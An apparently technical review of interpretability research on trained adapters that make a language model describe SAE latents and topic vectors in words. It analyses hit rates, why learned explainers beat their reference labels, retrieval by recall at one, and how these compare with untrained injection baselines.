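The standard adapter's hit rate at a single scale is less clear, but the experiment with labels in capital letters gives a rough estimate. On 1,000 of Goodfire's 8B latents, the adapter from that experiment had a hit rate of 42.8% at its best single scale and 60.7% when the scale was chosen separately for each latent. The standard adapter scored only about a point higher when its scale was also chosen for each latent, so its hit rate at a fixed scale is probably similar. The reference labels, with no such choice, reached 50.8% on the full set of held-out latents. At 8B, then, the adapter probably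 beats the reference labels only when the SAE can be used to choose among its answers.

Training does make the choice of scale less critical. Pepper and colleagues used Llama Scope's latents and an adapter with a low-rank term, and counted how many of the six scales produced a label with at least one hit in ten texts. All six scales worked for about 900 of the 3,243 latents, compared with about 290 for the untrained baseline. No scale worked for about 1,020 latents with the adapter and 1,660 without it. With the adapter, only some scales worked for the remaining 1,300 or so. A label from one random scale would have produced at least one hit for about half of all the latents, compared with 69% when any of the six could count.

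## Why can a learned explainer outscore the labels it learned from?

Pepper and colleagues trained their adapters only to reproduce reference labels, but an adapter could still outscore those labels for several reasons. Its labels may be better descriptions, either because training on thousands of labels averages out their random errors or because the references are so vague that they are easy to improve on. Its labels might also score higher without being better descriptions, because they suit generation scoring or because the same language model writes both the labels and the test texts. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the published results partly distinguish between them.

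### Averaging out errors

Pepper and colleagues favour the explanation that training the adapter averages out errors in the labels. The labelling pipeline writes each label once, with some random error, while the adapter fits a single function to tens of thousands of labels. They compare this to regression, where a fitted line can be closer to the truth than the noisy points it was fitted to.

Suppose the correct value for an input x is 2x, and someone fits a straight line to five imperfect labels by least squares.

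| x | Correct value | Noisy label | Fitted line (1.8x + 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 9.6 |

The mean squared error is 0.8 for the labels and 0.08 for the line. The line is worse at the last point, where the label was exactly right and the line is off by 0.4. The line also works on new inputs. At x = 2.5 it gives 5.1 instead of 5, whereas a new label would typically be off by about 1. The comparison on new inputs is the relevant one for the adapters, because Pepper and colleagues tested them on held-out latents.

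If every label is also too high by 1, the fitted line moves up by 1 as well, and its mean squared error rises to 1.08. More labels of the same kind could bring that down to 1 but no lower, because nothing in the data distinguishes an error that all the labels share from the truth.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give the general rule for students that, like least squares, project the labels onto the functions they can represent. In mean squared error,

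labels' error = R + U

student's error = R + A

where R is the part of the labels' error that the student can reproduce, U is the part it cannot, and A is the error it would make even with perfect labels. The student beats its labels when U is larger than A. In the first example R is 0.08, U is 0.72 and A is 0. The shared error raises R to 1.08 and leaves U unchanged.

A similar trade-off probably applies to an adapter, although it differs from a linear student in that a language model turns its output into text. A more flexible adapter can express more correct labels, which lowers A, but it can also copy more of the errors. This may be why no adapter form scores best in every case. The low-rank term raised the hit rate at 70B and lowered it at 8B. On Goodfire's 8B latents, fine-tuning the language model itself with rank-4 LoRA reached 62.3%, compared with 59.2% for the best adapter.

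### Earlier work on students and weak teachers

Other models had outperformed their training sources before these adapters did. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on transcripts of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They proved that low-temperature sampling, which favours the model's most probable moves, can produce this effect by filtering out mistakes that differ from player to player.

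In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, then trained GPT-2 on the experts' statements. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. That answer was usually right because, for a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on it while the other 80 scattered over many wrong ones. When the model sampled at a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert. Abreu and colleagues add that real non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case a majority vote can fail.

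The adapters had only one label per latent, so any averaging must happen across latents rather than over several labels for the same latent. The scalar affine adapter can memorise almost nothing about individual latents, so nearly everything specific to a latent must come from the frozen model.

Research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's answers, may therefore be a closer parallel than regression. In the original 2023 experiments, as *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, a GPT-4-level model learned from a GPT-2-level model and recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that starts at 60% accuracy, learns from a teacher at 70%, and ends at 75%. It investigates whether the gain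 comes from complementary knowledge, meaning knowledge the student already has and the teacher lacks. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show in a simplified mathematical model that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and rely on its own pre-training for features the teacher cannot capture.

Pepper and colleagues found that hit rates rose with the number of training labels and levelled off beyond 20,000 to 30,000. We would expect this pattern if random label errors were averaging out, but also if the explainer were just learning the task. A more direct test would be to reassign a known share of the training labels at random. If the hit rate barely fell, random errors would be averaging out.

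Such a test would not reveal shared errors, which labelling pipelines do make. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, found one in the labels for vision model features. A feature active on branches may get the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", because the images that activate it most contain birds. They examined the 300 features on which the standard method and their own differed most in how well the labels matched the active image regions. For one of the two models, the standard method named an animal for 125 features that theirs described as background. The count fell to 19 when they covered the inactive parts of each image before labelling. An explainer trained on the uncorrected labels would learn the same error.

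### References that are too vague

The label of latent 41101, about completing a code snippet, is too vague to single it out, because 50 other latents have the same label. If every text written from that label activated exactly one of the 51 latents, their average hit rate would be 1/51, or about 2%. Latent 41101 also scored about 2%, though in practice one text can activate several latents or none.

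The pipeline itself can make labels vague. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports an experiment on latents that stay active over long stretches of text. A language model often wrote detailed explanations when its examples came from a single context, but when they came from different contexts it wrote things like "a specific, named concept or entity within a broader category".

Very different latents can get similar labels when the labels are vague. He et al. measured this with 2,000 latents from Llama Scope, selecting the 10% of pairs whose decoder directions were least alike. If labels were unrelated to directions, about 10% of these pairs would rank in the top tenth of all pairs for label similarity. With Neuronpedia's default labels, 15.9% did, so these pairs were more likely than average to have similar labels. With labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.7% did.

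If vagueness is common across the labels, however, an adapter should learn it, and there is evidence that it does. When Pepper and colleagues injected a zero vector, leaving only the bias vector, the adapter trained on Goodfire's labels produced "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives". The adapter trained on capitalised labels was also vague on latent 41101 at an injection scale of 0.5, where it produced a label about the assistant explaining "a new concept or feature". At a scale of 1.3, the label was about event handling and callbacks.

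A larger scale therefore weakens this tendency. The adapter's labels are less vague than the ones it was trained on partly because the experimenters try six scales and keep the best result, a selection step that has little to do with averaging.

Cases of extreme improvement, where every wording of the reference failed completely, can add at most 0.7 points to the average hit rate on Goodfire's 8B latents and 2.7 points on Llama Scope's. The best adapter beat the paraphrases by 3.1 and 6.5 points respectively, so the worst references explain only part of its lead. References that are vague but not useless probably add more, although nobody has measured how much.

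### Labels that suit the test

The labelling model wrote the reference labels to summarise passages, but generation scoring uses them as instructions for a writer. A label can be a fair summary and still give the writer little guidance.

Wording affects the reference labels' hit rate more than their detection F1. At 70B, choosing among six paraphrases raised the hit rate by 10.4 points but F1 by only 0.028. At 8B, the same choice lowered F1 slightly.

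Some other tests on stored text also depend little on wording. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) rescored paraphrased labels for latents of two models and calculated what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between latents. A share of 1 would mean that paraphrasing changed nothing. For the two models, the share was 0.82 and 0.93 for detection and 0.86 and 0.93 for simulation, but only about 0.25 for fuzzing. The paper did not test generation scoring.

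An adapter trained on Wikipedia topics gives stronger evidence that an explainer can outscore the reference labels just by writing descriptions that suit the test. It was not trained on any labels for SAE latents, so it cannot have averaged out errors in them. It learned to write specific, encyclopedic descriptions. On Llama Scope's latents, its scalar affine form had a hit rate of 39.3%, compared with 36.6% for the reference labels. But its F1 in detection scoring was only 0.519, compared with 0.722 for the reference labels and 0.577 for the untrained baseline, so the higher hit rate did not come from better descriptions overall.

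The topic adapter had six candidates per latent, however, and the references scored higher, at 41.1%, once they also had six wordings. The adapter also did not beat the plain references on Goodfire's latents or on Gemma-2-9B, where it scored 17.1% and they scored 32.6%.

The style of the training labels seems to matter too. On Llama Scope's latents, the scalar affine adapter trained on Goodfire's labels had a slightly higher hit rate than the one trained on Llama Scope's own. This is more likely because Goodfire's labels suit the test than because they are of higher quality. Higher-quality labels should also have helped in detection, where the Goodfire-trained adapter did worse, with an F1 of 0.677 against 0.706. Samples from its bias vector often begin with "The assistant is", and a short conversation can easily show what an assistant does.

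### One model in several roles

In Pepper and colleagues' experiments, a single model, Llama, contains the latent, writes the generated label and the test conversations, and acts as the judge in detection scoring. The reference labels came from other models, such as Claude and GPT-4o-mini. Llama may write more suitable text from a phrase it would have chosen itself, because the phrase leads it back to the associations that produced the label. A different model, or a person, might read the same phrase differently.

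The way to isolate this effect is to change the writer and keep everything else the same. Let H(label, writer) be the average hit rate for a source of labels and a model that writes the conversations. Then

shared-model effect = [H(adapter, Llama) − H(reference, Llama)] − [H(adapter, other) − H(reference, other)].

If the adapter led by 9 points with Llama as the writer and by 4 with another model, the shared model would account for 5 of the 9 points. Llama would still process the finished conversations, because the latent is in Llama. The other writer should be about as capable as Llama, since a much better one might push both sources close to 100% and shrink the lead even if the shared model gave no advantage. Experimenters could also have an outside model reword the adapter's labels and have Llama reword the references.

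Without this experiment, the only evidence is indirect, and it suggests that sharing a model is not enough by itself. In the untrained baseline, Llama also writes both the labels and the conversations, yet at 8B its hit rates were well below the references'. Gemma also filled both roles in its own experiment, and its adapter had no lead over the paraphrases. These results rule out a large automatic advantage, but sharing a model could still add a few points for labels that are already roughly right.

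### Separating the explanations

The detection results are the best evidence on whether the adapters' labels are more accurate, because detection requires no writing and so doesn't reward a label for being a good prompt. At 70B, the adapters beat both the references and their paraphrases in detection. Either the adapters averaged out errors or they improved on vague references, and in both cases their labels contain better information. However, the 70B model was also the judge, so it may have understood its own phrasing better.

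At 8B, the best adapter only tied with the references in detection, and the adapter with the highest hit rate scored below them. This would be expected if the adapters' labels were easier to write from but no more accurate, so ease of writing probably explains most of the 8B lead in generation scoring. There may still be a small real improvement at this size, since the fine-tuned explainers in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* matched or slightly outscored their references in simulation.

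The Gemma results count against averaging as a general explanation. The scalar affine adapter beat the plain reference label there, by 38.9% to 32.6%, but paraphrasing the reference label raised its score just as much. Gemma's reference labels also came from a one-off pipeline, so if random errors were the main limit on reference labels, training should have given the adapter a lead over the paraphrased label too. Gemma's labels may share more errors, or the adapter's own mistakes may have cancelled the benefit, which would mean a larger R or A in Li and Cai's terms.

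### Training on activations instead of labels

An explainer can also learn directly from whether its labels work. Pepper and colleagues propose this as a future direction, and He and colleagues did it in *SAEExplainer*, released in June 2026. They first fine-tuned a language model to reproduce Neuronpedia's default labels for 10,000 to 40,000 latents. The second stage used activations as feedback:

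1. For each of several thousand new latents, the explainer writes six candidate labels.
2. A language model writes four short texts from each candidate.
3. The candidate's score is the latent's highest activation on any of the four texts.
4. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred label, w. The rejected label, l, is normally the best of the candidates that score at least 15% lower.
5. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the explainer more likely to write w and less likely to write l.

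For each pair, DPO minimises

−log σ(β log[p(w)/p₀(w)] − β log[p(l)/p₀(l)]),

where p is the explainer's current probability of writing a label, p₀ is its probability before this round of training, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly the loss holds the explainer to its earlier behaviour. He and colleagues then repeated the process with new candidates from the improved explainer.

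The test used 300 unseen latents per layer, and gpt-5.4-mini wrote the sentences. The scores below are the percentages of sentences that raised the latent above half of its recorded maximum activation.

| Model and layer | Default reference | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 27.8 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 54.5 |
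| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 33.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 27.9 | 49.7 | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 10 | 37.6 | 44.4 | 35.3 | 53.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 | 16.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 26.6 |

The explainer beat its training labels by 10 to 27 points even though its own model didn't write the test sentences. So a learned explainer can outscore its training labels without being built on the same model that writes the test sentences. This explainer's lead over the best labels from stronger models was smaller, at 3 to 9 points.

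On layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, imitation alone did not make the explainer outscore the default reference labels. The first round of DPO raised its pass rate on the test with neutral sentences by 20.3 points, and the second raised it further, to 68.0%. The rate before DPO must therefore have been below 47.7%, compared with 49.0% for the default references. So averaging gave no visible advantage when the explainer wrote one label per latent and another model wrote the test sentences. This is not a clean test of Pepper and colleagues' result, because the set-up also differs from theirs in other ways, including the layer and the use of fine-tuning.

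The training signal and the main test both measure how strongly a latent responds to text written from its label. He and colleagues used different prompts for the two, which stops the explainer from exploiting the wording of one prompt, but any weakness the two share would remain. For example, a list of trigger words can do well on both. The explainer's label for a latent about wireless networks includes "wifi", "ssid", "WPA" and "802.11", and text containing those words will probably activate the latent even if the label omits other things it responds to. The reward also depends on the best of only four texts, which favours labels that produce one very strong activation.

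He and colleagues found signs of this trade-off when they raised the number of candidates per latent from 2 to 10. The score on generated sentences rose steadily, while a score based on the latent's effect on the model's output fell. They conclude that optimising for maximum activation "inherently imposes a penalty on broad semantic fidelity".

Tests that played no part in training are therefore more informative. For the output-based score, the experimenters amplify a latent while the model writes, and a judge has to pick the resulting text out of three sets using only the label. The trained explainer beat the default references on all six layers, by 4 to 15 points. Three people also used each label to choose between a text that strongly activates the latent and a similar one that doesn't. Out of 50 latents, they were right on average 43.7 times with the trained explainer's labels, 40.7 with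 Claude's and 31.0 with the default references. Guessing would give 25. The improvement over the default references is too large to be chance and doesn't depend on any model's writing. With only 50 latents, the lead of three over Claude's labels could easily be luck.

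## What does recall at one measure in topic identification?

Recall at one is the share of generated labels that return the correct topic as the first search result. Pepper and colleagues use labels for contrastive topic vectors as search queries over about 50,000 topics, and they report a recall at one of 94%. These vectors allow a more direct test than latents do, because the correct topic is known from the prompt used to create each vector.

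### From a vector to a search result

The search needs one document per topic, and Pepper and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write them. For each Wikipedia title, Claude first chose one meaning, such as binary digits rather than part of a screwdriver for "Bit". It then wrote a request beginning "Tell me about" and five descriptions. They told Claude that every description must identify the topic uniquely. "Heinrich Heine" and "the author of Die Lorelei" were acceptable, but "German poet and writer of the 19th century" was not, because it fits many people. Claude went through the whole list four times. After duplicates were removed, each topic had 6 to 20 descriptions, with an average of 16.9.

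Claude sometimes misread a title. Left Ginza is part of the scripture of Mandaeism, but some of the descriptions placed it in Tokyo. Claude therefore also rated how consistently each topic's descriptions referred to one thing, and Pepper and colleagues kept the topics that scored 9 or 10 out of 10. A misreading repeated in all four runs would pass this filter. Pepper and colleagues consider that harmless. For "Bit" it would be, because the request also specifies the chosen meaning and the vector changes with it. It could matter for an obscure name if the request contained only the name and Llama associated it with the right meaning while the document described the wrong one. Such cases are probably rare, since even inconsistent topics made up only 0.7% of the list.

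The test itself has four steps.

1. An embedding model converts each topic's document into a vector. The document is the article title followed by a bulleted list of all its descriptions.
2. The explainer writes a label for a topic vector from the held-out set.
3. The embedding model converts the label into a vector too.
4. A script ranks all 49,637 documents by how close they are to the label and records the position of the correct one.

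The embedding model is GTE-large, which is separate from the model under study. According to *Recent advances in text embedding* (2024), it has 330 million parameters and was trained contrastively in two stages, first on a large unfiltered collection of text and then on a smaller, cleaner one. Contrastive training moves the vectors of matching texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. A label can therefore match its document without using the same words, as long as the embedding model treats the two as similar in meaning.

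The test uses the 4,964 held-out topics, but the search covers all 49,637 documents, so the correct document has to outrank those for the training topics as well as those for the other held-out topics.

### Recall at k and mean reciprocal rank

Let rᵢ be the rank of the correct document for the i-th of N labels. Then

recall at k = (1/N) Σ cᵢ, where cᵢ = 1 if rᵢ ≤ k, and 0 otherwise

mean reciprocal rank = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ.

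The five labels and ranks below are invented.

| Topic | Generated label | Rank | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | "bananas, the tropical fruit" | 1 | 1 |
| Riemann hypothesis | "the conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function" | 1 | 1 |
| Factorial | "products of integers in combinatorics" | 3 | 0.333 |
| Heinrich Heine | "a German Romantic poet" | 40 | 0.025 |
| Bit | "a metal tool for drilling holes" | 250 | 0.004 |

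Two of the five ranks are 1, so recall at one is 40%. Four are 100 or better, so recall at 100 is 80%. The mean reciprocal rank is 2.362 / 5, or 0.47. If a better label moved Heine from rank 40 to rank 2, the mean reciprocal rank would rise to 0.57, but neither recall figure would change.

A random ranking would put the correct document first 0.002% of the time (1 in 49,637) and in the top 100 about 0.2% of the time. A label can easily do much better than chance without identifying the topic. Suppose a topic is one of 500 in its field, and its label conveys only the field. If the search returned those 500 documents first, in random order, the correct one would be first 0.2% of the time and in the top 100 20% of the time. Labels that convey only the general area can therefore raise recall at 100 considerably, but a high recall at one requires labels that distinguish a topic from its neighbours.

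### One label or six

Pepper and colleagues report results with the full-rank adapter for one label per vector, generated at an injection scale of 1, and for the best of six labels, each generated at a different scale.

| Method | Measure | One label | Best of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-rank adapter | Recall at 1 | 82.9% | 93.7% |
| Untrained baseline | Recall at 1 | 0.04% | 1.3% |
| Full-rank adapter | Recall at 100 | 98.4% | 99.6% |
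| Untrained baseline | Recall at 100 | 0.9% | 17.2% |

With one label, the adapter ranks the correct document first for 82.9% of topics, between 2nd and 100th for 15.5%, and outside the top 100 for 1.6%. The mean reciprocal rank is therefore between 0.83 and 0.91, depending on whether the documents in the middle group are closer to rank 100 or rank 2.

The best-of-six result is the share of topics for which at least one of the six labels ranks the correct document first. For each topic, the procedure keeps the smallest of the six ranks that the labels give the correct document, so it can't be run without knowing which document is correct. If the six ranks for a topic are 8, 1, 30, 2, 500 and 4,000, the topic counts as a success, although five of the six labels failed.

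A user with the SAE can choose among labels for a latent by checking the latent's activity, but a user with an unknown activation vector has no correct document to check the labels against. The 82.9% is therefore a better guide to what a user would get from the adapter than the 93.7%, which is how often the right answer is among six candidates. A user could look for agreement among the six labels, but Pepper and colleagues report no results for such a rule.

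Pepper and colleagues did not use select-then-rescore here because the same label always gets the same rank, so there is no scoring noise to remove. That is correct, but the dependence on the answer remains.

The extra labels help less than they would if their errors were independent. Two independent labels that each miss 17.1% of topics would both miss about 3%, yet all six labels together missed 6.3%. Unless most of the six scales work much worse than a scale of 1, the failures must be concentrated in certain topics that the adapter gets wrong at any scale.

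An injection scale of 1 seems to have been an especially poor choice for the untrained baseline, which scored 0.04% at that scale, or about two topics out of 4,964. The baseline's best-of-six score, which counts a topic as correct if the label from any of six scales is right, was 1.3%. That score cannot exceed the sum of the six separate scores, so they must have averaged at least 0.22%, about five times the score at a scale of 1. Comparing 82.9% with 0.04% therefore exaggerates the benefit of training, though the adapter's lead is enormous in both comparisons.

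### Other adapters and other models

The 94% comes from an adapter with nearly 17 million parameters. The scalar affine adapter, which has 4,097 parameters, reaches 79.4%. This difference is easy to miss in the study's abstract because the 94% appears in a sentence that opens with the claim that the scalar affine form is sufficient.

The table gives recall at 1 and then recall at 100, in percent. All the figures are best of six.

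| Adapter | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on topics, full rank | 93.7 / 99.6 | 81.3 / 98.5 | 52.6 / 95.2 |
| Trained on topics, scalar affine plus rank 64 | – | 74.1 / 98.1 | 51.3 / 93.4 |
| Trained on topics, scalar affine | 79.4 / 97.9 | 46.9 / 93.3 | 8.3 / 59.8 |
| Trained on Llama Scope or Gemma Scope labels, scalar affine | 8.7 / 44.6 | 3.2 / 46.5 | – |
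| Trained on Llama Scope or Gemma Scope labels, scalar affine plus low rank | 0.8 / 13.4 | 0.3 / 14.7 | – |
| Trained on Goodfire labels, scalar affine | 8.4 / 42.9 | – | – |
| Trained on Goodfire labels, scalar affine plus low rank | 2.8 / 19.9 | – | – |
| Untrained baseline | 1.3 / 17.2 | – | 0.02 / 3.1 |

The full-rank adapter performs best on all three models, but its recall at one falls from 93.7% on Llama to 52.6% on Qwen. Its recall at 100 hardly changes, so on Qwen it still finds the right area for nearly every topic but fails much more often than on Llama to pick out the exact topic.

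Recall at one varies far more between models with the scalar affine adapter. This adapter cannot rotate a vector, so it depends on a direction having roughly the same meaning in the middle of the network as at the input. The results suggest that this holds fairly well for Llama and poorly for Qwen. Adding a rank-64 correction raises Qwen's recall at one from 8.3% to 51.3%, almost as high as with the full matrix. The finding that a scalar affine adapter is enough therefore does not extend to topic identification on Qwen.

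Pepper and colleagues also trained a full-rank adapter for each of four sizes of Qwen, using vectors from all the layers in the middle half of the model. With one label per vector, their online summary gives an average recall at 100 over those layers of 74.4% for the 7B model, 77.2% for 14B, 81.4% for 32B and 84.8% for 72B. Recall at one, averaged the same way, also rises with size. But on each model's best single layer, the 32B model had a recall at one of 32.3%, lower than the 14B model's 39.9%. Pepper and colleagues point out that both models have activation vectors of 5,120 entries, so the larger model's adapter has no more parameters than the smaller one's. The 32B model's best layer was also unusually early, at layer 24 of 64. Both models' best-layer scores are less than half of Llama's 82.9%, although each Qwen adapter handled vectors from many layers and Llama's handled only one.

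Adapters trained on SAE labels do badly at this task. None exceeds 8.7% at rank 1, and the low-rank version trained on Llama Scope does worse than the untrained baseline on both measures. The scalar affine versions still place the correct topic in the top 100 for more than 40% of the vectors. This pattern is expected if the labels describe general categories. For example, when the input is a zero vector, so that the bias vector determines the label, the adapter trained on Llama Scope writes "references to specific locations and their characteristics". That might describe a latent fairly, but it fits thousands of places. Low recall at one is therefore partly due to training on SAE labels, which led these adapters to write general descriptions, and does not show that they misread the vectors.

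### Why a full-rank adapter works on topics

On topic vectors, the full-rank adapter had a loss of 1.160 on unseen pairs, compared with 1.366 for the scalar affine adapter. On SAE latents, however, the full-rank adapter overfits. Pepper and colleagues' explanation is that over 90% of the variation among topic vectors lies in about 200 dimensions, far fewer than the SAE decoder directions occupy.

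A small example shows why this matters for memorisation. Suppose the training set consists of h₁ = (1, 0, 0), h₂ = (0, 1, 0) and h₃ = (0, 0, 1). Each vector selects its own column of the matrix W, so training can give each one any output at all. The adapter can store three separate answers and learn nothing that applies to a fourth vector. Now replace h₃ with (1, 1, 0). Because W is linear,

Wh₃ = Wh₁ + Wh₂,

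so the output for h₃ follows from the other two. W can produce good labels for all three vectors only if the relation between vectors and meanings has some regularity, and a regularity of that kind is likely to hold for new vectors as well.

The same reasoning applies to the full-size matrix. If the inputs lie in 200 dimensions, only about 4,096 × 200 = 819,000 of the matrix's nearly 17 million degrees of freedom affect the outputs, and the training set has more than 200 topic vectors for each of those dimensions. Goodfire's SAE for the 8B model has only about ten training latents per dimension, so the matrix can fit each one individually much more easily.

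Another possible explanation is that each topic has many labels and each latent has only one. Pepper and colleagues tested this by changing the number of labels. When the article title was a topic's only label, the full-rank adapter showed some memorisation, since its loss on the training pairs fell below its loss on unseen pairs, but the loss on unseen pairs kept falling until the end of training. When each of Goodfire's latents had six labels, the original and five paraphrases, the loss on unseen pairs began to rise 36% of the way through the first pass over the data.

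These experiments are good evidence against label count as the main cause. They support the dimensionality explanation less directly, because the two datasets also differ in other ways. For example, topic descriptions are nearly always correct, whereas many SAE labels are wrong or vague, and an adapter with millions of parameters could overfit by memorising those errors. Paraphrasing would not remove them, since five paraphrases of a wrong label are also wrong. One could test the dimensionality explanation by training on a subset of latents whose decoder directions lie close to a 200-dimensional subspace. Pepper and colleagues call dimensionality the "leading hypothesis" in their discussion and "the operative factor" in their appendix, and the evidence fits the first description better.

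Dimensionality may also explain why the full-rank adapter trained on topics was the worst explainer of SAE latents. Training on topics determines what W does in about 200 dimensions but barely constrains it in the other 3,900 or so. A typical decoder direction lies mostly in those other dimensions, where W's output is close to arbitrary. The scalar affine adapter treats every direction alike, so what it learns from topics carries over to SAE latents.

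### What else affects the rank

A reasonable label can still miss first place because the index contains similar topics. In an example from *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026), a search for a flight to Montreal returns a flight to Toronto first, a hotel in Montreal second and the correct flight third. Recall at one counts this search as a complete failure, even though each of the top two results matches part of the request.

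Pepper and colleagues' demonstration shows how this could happen with topics. They gave the model the prompt "Tell me about propagating gradients back through a neural network", which is not in the dataset, and sampled five labels from the adapter. Four of them mention backpropagation, the standard name for this procedure. The other is "automatic differentiation in deep learning and computational science". Backpropagation is a special case of automatic differentiation, so a person might accept this label as roughly right, but it would probably retrieve the wrong document from an index with one document per topic. Recall at one therefore depends on how finely the index divides a subject. If Pepper and colleagues had used a list of 5,000 very different topics, the same labels would have scored higher.

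The embedding model also makes mistakes. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested several embedding-based search models on pairs of documents that differed in one respect, using 250 queries for each comparison. The models ranked documents higher if they were shorter, had the relevant sentence near the beginning, spelled a name exactly as in the query, or repeated the name. When a document without the answer had several of these advantages, the models ranked the document with the answer above it less than 10% of the time. The paper did not test GTE-large, which may be more or less prone to these errors.

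If GTE-large has similar biases, they would favor labels that contain the topic's title, because the title starts each document and probably recurs in many of the descriptions below it. A label that identifies the topic correctly without naming it would benefit less. Claude's instructions reduced this problem by requiring at least one description per run that does not begin with the title, which adds other names and phrases for a label to match. A bias toward short documents might also rank a topic with 6 descriptions above one with 20 because its document is shorter, regardless of the label.

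The adapters trained on topics may also benefit from matching the style of the index, because they learned from Claude's descriptions of the training topics and the index consists of Claude's descriptions too. The Llama adapter shows this influence when the input is a zero vector, for which it writes "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". Claude was instructed to write descriptions in this form, as a phrase that singles out one topic without necessarily naming it.

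A label cannot score high just by matching the style of the index. All 49,637 documents share that style, so matching it should bring a label closer to all of them by about the same amount, and the content still determines which is nearest. Researchers have also found that such search systems tend to rank text by language models higher, a bias that *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) investigates. Claude wrote every document in the index, so this bias favours no topic over another.

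Style matters more when comparing explainers. An adapter trained on topics learns to write specific descriptions that suit the search, while one trained on SAE labels learns to write general ones. This difference must account for part of the gap between 79.4% and 8.7% for the two scalar affine adapters on Llama. An outside model could rewrite both sets of labels in a common style, without adding information, to show how much of the gap is due to phrasing, but this would not make general labels specific. Phrasing like Claude's is not essential for retrieval, since descriptions that the Qwen models wrote from an ordinary prompt also did well.

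A first-place result confirms only that the label has the right topic. For Chuuk Lagoon, a held-out topic in the online summary by Pepper and colleagues, the adapter wrote "Chuuk Lagoon, the site of the largest naval battle in history". The name alone should be enough to retrieve the right document, but the rest is false, because the American attack on a Japanese base there in 1944 was not the largest naval battle in history. Lindsey makes a similar distinction in experiments that ask models to report on concepts injected into their activations. The experimenter can verify that a model noticed the injection and named the right concept, but any further details may be embellishment.

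Naming the topic is also a fairly modest achievement when the name was in the prompt, because an adapter could score perfectly by learning to repeat the name from vectors that carried little else about the topic. The backpropagation example is encouraging because the word does not appear in the prompt, so the model must have connected the description with the concept at some point. But most of the 4,964 test prompts contain the topic's usual name, and the retrieval score does not distinguish a label that only recovers the name from one that reflects the model's other information about the topic.

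## What do untrained baselines show, and which other baselines are needed?

Trained adapters beat the untrained baseline on most tests, sometimes by a wide margin. On topic vectors, for example, recall at one was 82.9% with a trained adapter and 0.04% with the untrained baseline. This shows that training improved the labels, but not necessarily by helping the adapter extract more information from the vector, because training also teaches it the labels' usual style and vocabulary, which are the same for every input.

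### How untrained injection fails

Kharlapenko and colleagues reported in 2024 that the method's main weakness is that it works only within a limited range of injection scales for each latent. Below that range, the model writes explanations that are wrong and often contradict one another, probably because the signal is too weak for the model to pick up. Above it, the explanations are so generic that they would fit almost any word or phrase. The text is fluent at every scale, so fluency doesn't show whether the scale is suitable.

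They looked for a way to choose the scale automatically. One candidate was self-similarity, the cosine similarity between the latent's direction and the model's activation vector at the end of the prompt, but it kept rising after the explanations had turned generic. Another was the entropy of the first word of the answer, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities for that word are. Entropy often had a local minimum near the best scale, but its lowest value was usually at small scales and sometimes at zero, where the prompt contains no information about the latent. A weighted combination ranked the best scale in the top three much more often than either measure alone, but no rule found the right scale for every latent.

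Some of the untrained method's wrong explanations still reflect information from the vector. It explained one latent, which was active on words beginning with "Char", as a gift, apparently by way of "charity", or as something charming. Because the vector clearly influenced these explanations, the untrained baseline is a poor stand-in for what the model would write with no vector.

More recent results for untrained methods are no better. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, recorded the activation vector of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of short texts. Each method then had to answer one question about the gist of the text and one about a detail, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1. At their best layers, the two untrained methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, averaged 0.03 and 0.12, while three trained readers averaged between 0.42 and 0.49.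 The untrained methods gave answers to about 98% of the questions. On a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, SelfIE scored 0.04.

The untrained method is a weak baseline. An adapter could achieve a much lower loss by making the model write typical labels, even if it did not use the vector.

### How much of the gain is format?

The scalar affine adapter, f(h) = αh + b, adds the same bias vector b to every input. Pepper and colleagues compared the losses of successive adapter forms on unseen pairs and attributed about 85% of the improvement in loss to this vector.

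| Adapter | Loss, Llama Scope latents | Loss, topic vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 4.834 | 3.858 |
| Scale only | 4.543 | 3.523 |
| Scalar affine | 1.787 | 1.366 |
| Best form | 1.619 | 1.160 |

On the latents, adding the bias to the scale-only adapter lowers the loss by 2.756, about 86% of the total improvement of 3.215. For topic vectors, the share is 80%.

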